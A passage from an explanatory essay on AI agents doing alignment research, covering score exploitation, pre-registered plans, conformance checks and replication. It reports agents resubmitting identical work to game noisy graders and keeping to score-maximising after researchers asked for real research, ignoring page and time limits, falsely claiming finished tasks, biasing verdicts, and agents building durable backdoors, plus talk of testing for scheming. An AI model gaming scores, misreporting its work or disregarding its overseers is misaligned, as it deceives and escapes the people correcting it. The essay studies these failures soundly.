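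The fixed score still missed that the chosen methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. A method failed the check on general abilities only if a test score clearly fell, and with 200 questions about following instructions, that took a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. On this test, the chosen methods scored lower than the untrained model for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass, but drops in all ten cases are very unlikely to be chance.

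### Whether human ideas helped

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

Chen and colleagues say that this comparison favours the agents. The humans submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could learn from each score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it for the reason given above.

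A second comparison is more relevant to written plans. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human idea, which the agents had to try faithfully before moving on, and 30 without one. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that different starting directions helped. But all the agents in the later study began with a shared literature survey, which may have given them much of what a human idea would. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

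The result is also limited to work in which a human had already decided what counted as a failure, chosen the tests and checked them by hand. After that, an agent with a fast and fairly reliable score may not need to be told where to start. A researcher who wants to know why the fifth honesty model deceived so often has no such score.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

The three automated runs that Arcadia Impact described in August 2026 show how much depends on the score. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions, which a system scored on a held-out measure and ranked on a leaderboard. The researchers also paused agents, copied their conversations and asked the copies what they were trying to achieve.

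In the first run, agents taught a model bundles of artificial concepts. The run's steady progress had hidden the agent that optimised directly against the held-out measure. Another agent decided that the measure was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping one would score well by chance.

In the second run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive later training. The measure was accidentally far too easy, and the agents reached the maximum score almost at once. They then invented harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor last. The researchers call this by far the most successful of the three runs. They think the agents did better work because they could no longer raise their score. When the researchers repeated the run with one fewer agent, the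 new agents behaved in much the same way.

In the third run, the agents had to write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions have taken over the AI safety community, and a language model graded it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text until it got a higher grade. When the researchers stepped in and asked for real research, the agents stuck to their original instruction to maximise the score. A second attempt with a different model went the same way. One agent started collecting data after a restart had cleared its memory, but it went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place.

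The researchers suspect that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged the gaming by suggesting to the agents that misrepresentation was acceptable. A pre-specified plan does not fix the conclusion.

Three tasks, two of them repeated, are not enough evidence that an exhausted score causes good research. The tasks differed in many other ways, and it is much easier to test whether a backdoor lasts than whether a blog post is persuasive. There is better evidence for the noise problem, because agents in both Anthropic studies also resubmitted work to get lucky scores. A warning may not prevent this. One reader of the case studies had told Claude, in a personal project on simplifying images, that only its score on a hidden test would count, but Claude's last 13 submissions were still one algorithm with different random seeds.

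### Two open questions at Princeton

The research that most needs exploration often has no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tests agents on this kind of work. A Princeton-led team took the main question from each of two unpublished papers. One was about the personalities that language models take on, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that its data have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in credit for model calls and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded each of the agent's papers as they would a submission to a major conference, giving the one on personalities 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

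The graders found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were disappointing, and moved on to something less ambitious. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. By the end, each agent had spent less than half of its credit. The agents' own automated reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

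Both agents also ignored simple instructions about exploration time and paper length. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread. A rule did prevent the agents from starting to write during the first 48 hours, but another agent could lift it if it judged that they had explored enough. A timer that no agent could override would have worked better.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and had answered the same questions themselves in their own way. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on the question about changing data, had most of the same problems, although it did find a realistic dataset and used its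 whole budget in just over two days. The team had not yet tested the strongest models.

A detailed plan wouldn't have helped much at the start, because nobody could have told the agents which idea would work. But the researcher could have decided in advance how much evidence they needed before abandoning one. In the honesty study, a training method that actually lowers deception by 8 points will appear to lower it by less than 5 about 30% of the time with one training run per arm, and about 12% of the time with five. A program can enforce a rule such as "Do not drop an idea after fewer than five runs per arm", and the agents can still choose which ideas to try.

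### Repeating the finding with a separate agent

A researcher can also let an agent explore without a plan and then treat whatever it finds as a proposal. The agent writes up the finding as a procedure, and a separate agent carries out that procedure on new data. This second step is an ordinary pre-specified experiment, with a plan that a person can read, change and freeze.

The studies above include partial versions of this, with mixed results. Wen and colleagues applied two of their agents' methods to mathematics and programming problems, allowing changes only to the settings. One worked on both kinds of problem, while the other failed on programming. They also tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's own training system with a much larger model, where it gained half a point, which is within the noise. Two of Shin's three methods held up on later data. At best, about one in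 six of the revised claims about the brain proposed in *CONFIRM* passed again. Chen and colleagues did much better, with improvements on the hidden test for all ten failures, probably because their agents had to improve on several different tests at once. When agents worked toward a single test, the result didn't carry over.

Running the original code on new data tests the finding, but not whether anyone understands it. This is a growing problem, because the agents at Arcadia Impact described their work in language that became harder to follow as the runs went on. The reader with the image project suggested having the exploring agent submit only written instructions, then scoring what a different agent builds from them. If the instructions are good enough for the second agent, a person should be able to follow the important parts too.

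For the honesty study, the exploring agent might write, "If all the sales conversations come in the first tenth of training, the rate of deceptive answers to sales prompts will be at least 5 percentage points higher than if the conversations are spread evenly." The researcher adds new prompts, new seeds and the rest of the plan. The second agent then trains five models on each ordering without seeing the first agent's code, notes or results.

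If the difference doesn't appear, she won't know whether the finding was false or the instructions were incomplete. She can find out by using the first agent's original code to train another ten models with new seeds. If the difference appears there, the instructions left something out, perhaps a setting that the first agent changed early on and didn't mention. If it doesn't appear there either, the order of the training examples probably doesn't explain the fifth model, and the first agent can go back to that model's false answers and look for another explanation.

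## What a faithfully executed plan does not show

Suppose the executor in the honesty study trains all ten models, the rate of deceptive answers falls from 30% to 22%, and the researcher finds no deviations when she checks the record. This conformance check lets her be confident that the executor followed her plan, but it doesn't show whether the plan was a good test of honesty.

Her plan counts an answer as deceptive if the model denies the fact. But a model playing the car salesperson can mislead a customer without denying anything, for instance by saying, "The last owner loved it." Suppose the models without honesty training deny the fact on 300 of the 1,000 prompts and mislead without denying it on another 100, while the trained models deny it on 220 and mislead without denying it on another 200. Denials have fallen by 8 percentage points, so the decision rule returns "supported", even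 though the total number of misleading answers, including denials, has risen from 400 to 420.

An executor can also depart from the plan and still reach a correct conclusion. If it corrected the definition of deception halfway through without reporting the change, it would have broken the plan, but its conclusion might well be closer to the truth.

A faithfully executed plan can still mislead if it uses a poor measure or leaves open how to interpret the result. It can also mislead if the executor makes small choices that the plan doesn't cover and that all push the result in the same direction.

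### When the measure misses the point

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is especially prone to the first problem, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether a result meets them. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

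Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. For example, people can tell whether a photo contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed in because they thought light waves needed something to travel through. Physicists eventually corrected the mistake through experiments. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

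In the honesty study, the number of runs can be counted from the logs, but it takes judgment to decide what to conclude from 1,000 invented prompts about how a model will treat real people. Alignment researchers can't avoid this kind of judgment as long as they have to rely on proxies. Freezing the plan keeps the proxy from changing but doesn't improve it.

A plan helps most with the judgment calls inside tasks that seem well defined, such as those in automated red teaming, because a person can make these calls in advance. But the plan can only settle the calls that person anticipates.

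Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't. For example, an agent might write a test for scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to any model that saw the name.

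A plan gives some protection against persuasive but false reports, because a persuasive write-up can't change a count of completed runs. Such reports are common on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. But a conformance check could easily miss a revealing file name, because the honesty plan leaves file layout to the executor and so allows any name. That does no harm in the honesty study, where the small model receives only the prompts. If the model under test could browse the files, a revealing name could ruin the experiment without breaking the plan.

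The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* similarly argues that a specification fixed in advance can expose an agent that quietly substitutes an easier task, and that complete logs can expose a number that no run produced. But an accurate log can record a biased measurement. The survey's example is research that uses language models in place of human participants, where replication audits found effects that were in the right direction but too large. The logs may include every step of such a study, but only a comparison with real people would reveal the problem.

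The researcher in the honesty study could make such a comparison before she freezes the plan. She could show 100 answers from an untrained model to people who don't know the facts, ask them what they now believe about the car, and compare their replies with the judge model's labels. If answers labeled "not deceptive" leave people believing that the gearbox is fine, she needs a different definition.

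The choice of statistical test raises the same problem. The survey argues that agents have automated the calculation of p-values but not the decision about whether a test suits the question, has enough data and accounts for the other tests they ran. This is a judgment about existing systems, and the survey doesn't measure how often agents choose the wrong test. It also warns about agents that change a method, a dataset and a setting at once and then credit the method with the improvement. When a person writes the plan, she makes these decisions instead of the agent, and the agent will correctly calculate the test she chose even if it is the wrong one.

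### Combining many results

A single study rarely settles whether a model is safe, so someone has to combine the evidence from many. Bowkis and colleagues think this could lead to a wrong conclusion even if every study is sound. They imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that a new model is not scheming, and all relying on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten may fail together.

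Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a scheming model has an even chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten with probability

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case a scheming model passes every test. The probability of passing all ten becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.10,

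which is about a hundred times higher. Ten flawless conformance checks would not change this figure.

Agents could make the problem worse. Agents built on the same model share training data and habits, so they may share blind spots. They can also produce so many papers that people struggle to see which ones depend on each other.

A defender of written plans might reply that a researcher can divide a large question into small ones, each with its own plan, so that every judgment is in writing and someone can examine it. She could also search the plans for shared assumptions, such as the same judge model or set of prompts.

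Bowkis and colleagues discuss a closely related idea, which is to break a task that is too hard to judge into easier parts. They accept that this is useful when the parts really are easier to judge. But some parts will still be hard to judge, such as how much evidence an experiment on one model provides about whether a different, more capable model is scheming. Misjudging one important experiment could invalidate the whole assessment.

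Bowkis and colleagues have a more serious doubt about combining the answers. In AI debate, one of the methods they consider, two AI systems argue about a claim and a person judges the step on which the systems disagree. This suits a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if every step is right. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody fully knows, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods don't handle this well. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

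So smaller plans would make the known connections between studies easier to find, but they wouldn't reveal a blind spot that all the executors share, and nobody would think to mention it in a plan.

### When the verdict is left open

The honesty plan has a decision rule, but many plans don't, and without one an agent can choose its conclusion after seeing the results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this happens. Their test question was whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already studied it with a shared dataset, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

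Two agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), each carried out the study 20 times under each of three instructions. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, analysed the data and gave a verdict. One instruction was neutral, and another told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support. The third told it to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

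| Agent | Instruction | Average share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis | Runs with the verdict "support" (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 |
| Claude Code | Belief | 18.6% | 5 |
| Claude Code | Seek support | 26.0% | 18 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 |
| Codex | Belief | 26.5% | 4 |
| Codex | Seek support | 24.7% | 5 |

When Claude Code was told to look for support for the hypothesis, the share of its verdicts in favour rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates changed little. The estimates alone would suggest that the instruction had almost no effect. Codex hardly reacted to the instruction.

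Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral instruction, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included an explicit rule for deciding the verdict. With the instruction to seek support, eight of 20 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in "support".

That can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 runs ended in "support", at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have been among them. With the neutral instruction, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended that way. An agent that knows which answer its user wants can write a lenient rule or ignore a strict one. In one run, the agent acknowledged that its conclusion depended on how it summarised the estimates, but chose a looser summary over the test that its main analysis called for. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two.

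*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the paper, prints the agents' instructions in full. They list what each plan must specify, including the countries, the measures, the statistical model and the sensitivity analyses, but they don't require a decision rule. At the end, the agent must choose between "support", "lack of support" and "not testable". Claude Code also had many results to choose from. With the neutral instruction, its plans implied about 20 statistical models per run, but it ran 53 on average.

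A missing rule doesn't always lead to a biased verdict. None of Codex's neutral plans had one, yet its verdicts stayed fairly stable under all three instructions. Claude Code was following its instructions, so its verdicts aren't evidence of deceit. The experiment covers only one question and two agents, and nobody gave human researchers the same instruction. But people's verdicts can also depart from their estimates. Among the 73 human teams, the share of supportive results accounted for only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

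A person should write the decision rule before the work starts, and code should apply it. The honesty study already does both. But the code returns only "supported" or "not supported", and the executor writes the rest of the report. The executor could report "not supported" in the results and still describe the same fall of 4.6 points as "a promising improvement in honesty" in the summary.

The researcher can prevent much of this by writing the conclusion's main sentence in advance, with a blank for the number: "On these 1,000 prompts, honesty training lowered the rate of outright denials by __ percentage points." The executor can still discuss what the result might mean under a separate heading. Writing the sentence is also a quick way to test the plan. If it sounds disappointingly narrow, the researcher may want a better measure before she trains ten models.

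### Choices too small for the plan

Even a detailed plan leaves some choices to the executor. Under the honesty plan, the executor must choose a learning rate for both arms by the same search, but the plan doesn't list the values to try. If the executor tries only values that happen to suit the honesty training data, the models without honesty training may come out worse than they should, which may lead them to give more false answers. The executor would still have followed the plan, because both arms had the same search.

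Kohler and colleagues found that written methods often leave such choices open. Alizadeh and colleagues saw the same when their two agents tried to reproduce a 2014 paper on immigration. The data coded unstated household income as 999,996, and neither the paper nor its supplement explained how to treat that value. Choices like this changed the sample size by up to about 1,000 people.

Such choices do limited damage if they fall at random. Suppose the honesty study leaves ten of them open, and each one moves the measured fall by half a point up or down. If the directions are random, the total typically comes to about

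0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.6 points

in one direction or the other, which is less than the variation between seeds. If all ten lean the same way, they add up to 5 points, which is the whole threshold. An agent might lean this way without any plan to mislead, simply because it stops looking for problems once a result looks right. An agent that wanted a particular result could also make these choices deliberately, and its work would still pass the conformance check.

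The researcher could test for a lean by giving the executor sham studies in which both arms get equivalent training data, so that the true difference is zero. The measured falls should then average about zero. With 20 sham studies of ten models each, the average would have a standard error of

2.5/√20 ≈ 0.6 points,

so a lean of 2 points would be easy to see. This takes 200 small training runs, and it works only if the executor can't tell that the studies are shams. It may be hard to hide this from an executor that reads the training data.

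### Other reasons to trust a result

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. In the honesty study, the output is a claim about honesty training, and the process is everything that led to that claim, including the executor. A conformance check evaluates only the part of the process that the plan describes.

Carlsmith points out that people usually evaluate both an output and the process that produced it. A researcher reading a colleague's paper judges the argument, but she often also has good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get it right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI. Checking the AI's work against the plan can replace some of it, because she can count the runs without knowing the AI's motives. She still depends on the AI's care and good faith for everything the plan leaves open.

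Independent replication is a more direct test of the output, and how much it reveals depends on how much the new study differs from the original. The table covers four possible flaws in the honesty study.

| Flaw | Would a conformance check reveal it? | Would repeating the plan with a new executor and new seeds? | Would a new study with a better measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executor left out a run | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
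| The honesty-trained models did well by luck | No | Probably | Probably |
| The learning rates favoured one arm | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| The trained models mislead without denying the fact | No | No | Yes |

Repeating the plan is very good at ruling out luck. If honesty training does nothing, the probability that two independent studies both succeed is 0.024², or about 1 in 1,700. But a repeat with the same prompts and definition of deception will reproduce any fault in them. A new executor might also choose the same unsuitable learning rates, especially if it runs on the same model.

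Human science shows why replication matters. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recalls a 2015 project in which only 36% of psychology studies replicated with statistically significant results. It also predicts that the amount of work to verify could outgrow people's capacity to verify it by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. That estimate is very rough because it extrapolates the recent growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete and assumes that human capacity stays the same. It also leaves out the help that agents could give, since an agent can repeat a frozen plan with about the same resources as the original run.

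Outsiders often don't get the materials they need to reproduce a run. Of the 24 automated research systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examined, 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the necessary random seeds or execution traces.

Evaluating the agent itself would help with the choices that plans leave open. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished research projects too recent to be in their training data, so that the right answers are known but the agent hasn't seen them. A good record on such projects is a reason to trust the agent with small decisions, but it measures average performance and is weak evidence about any single study. It may also fail to carry over to questions that nobody can check, where people most need to trust the agent.

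Scoring by outcome can replace much of this when the score is trustworthy, but agents learn to exploit a score that only approximates the goal. *Autonomous Research Agents* ranks checks by how hard it is for a false claim to pass them. A model's judgment of its own work is at the bottom, and tests that run a program or compare a prediction with a physical measurement are near the top. Proof assistants, which are programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step is valid, rank highest. Even a proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.
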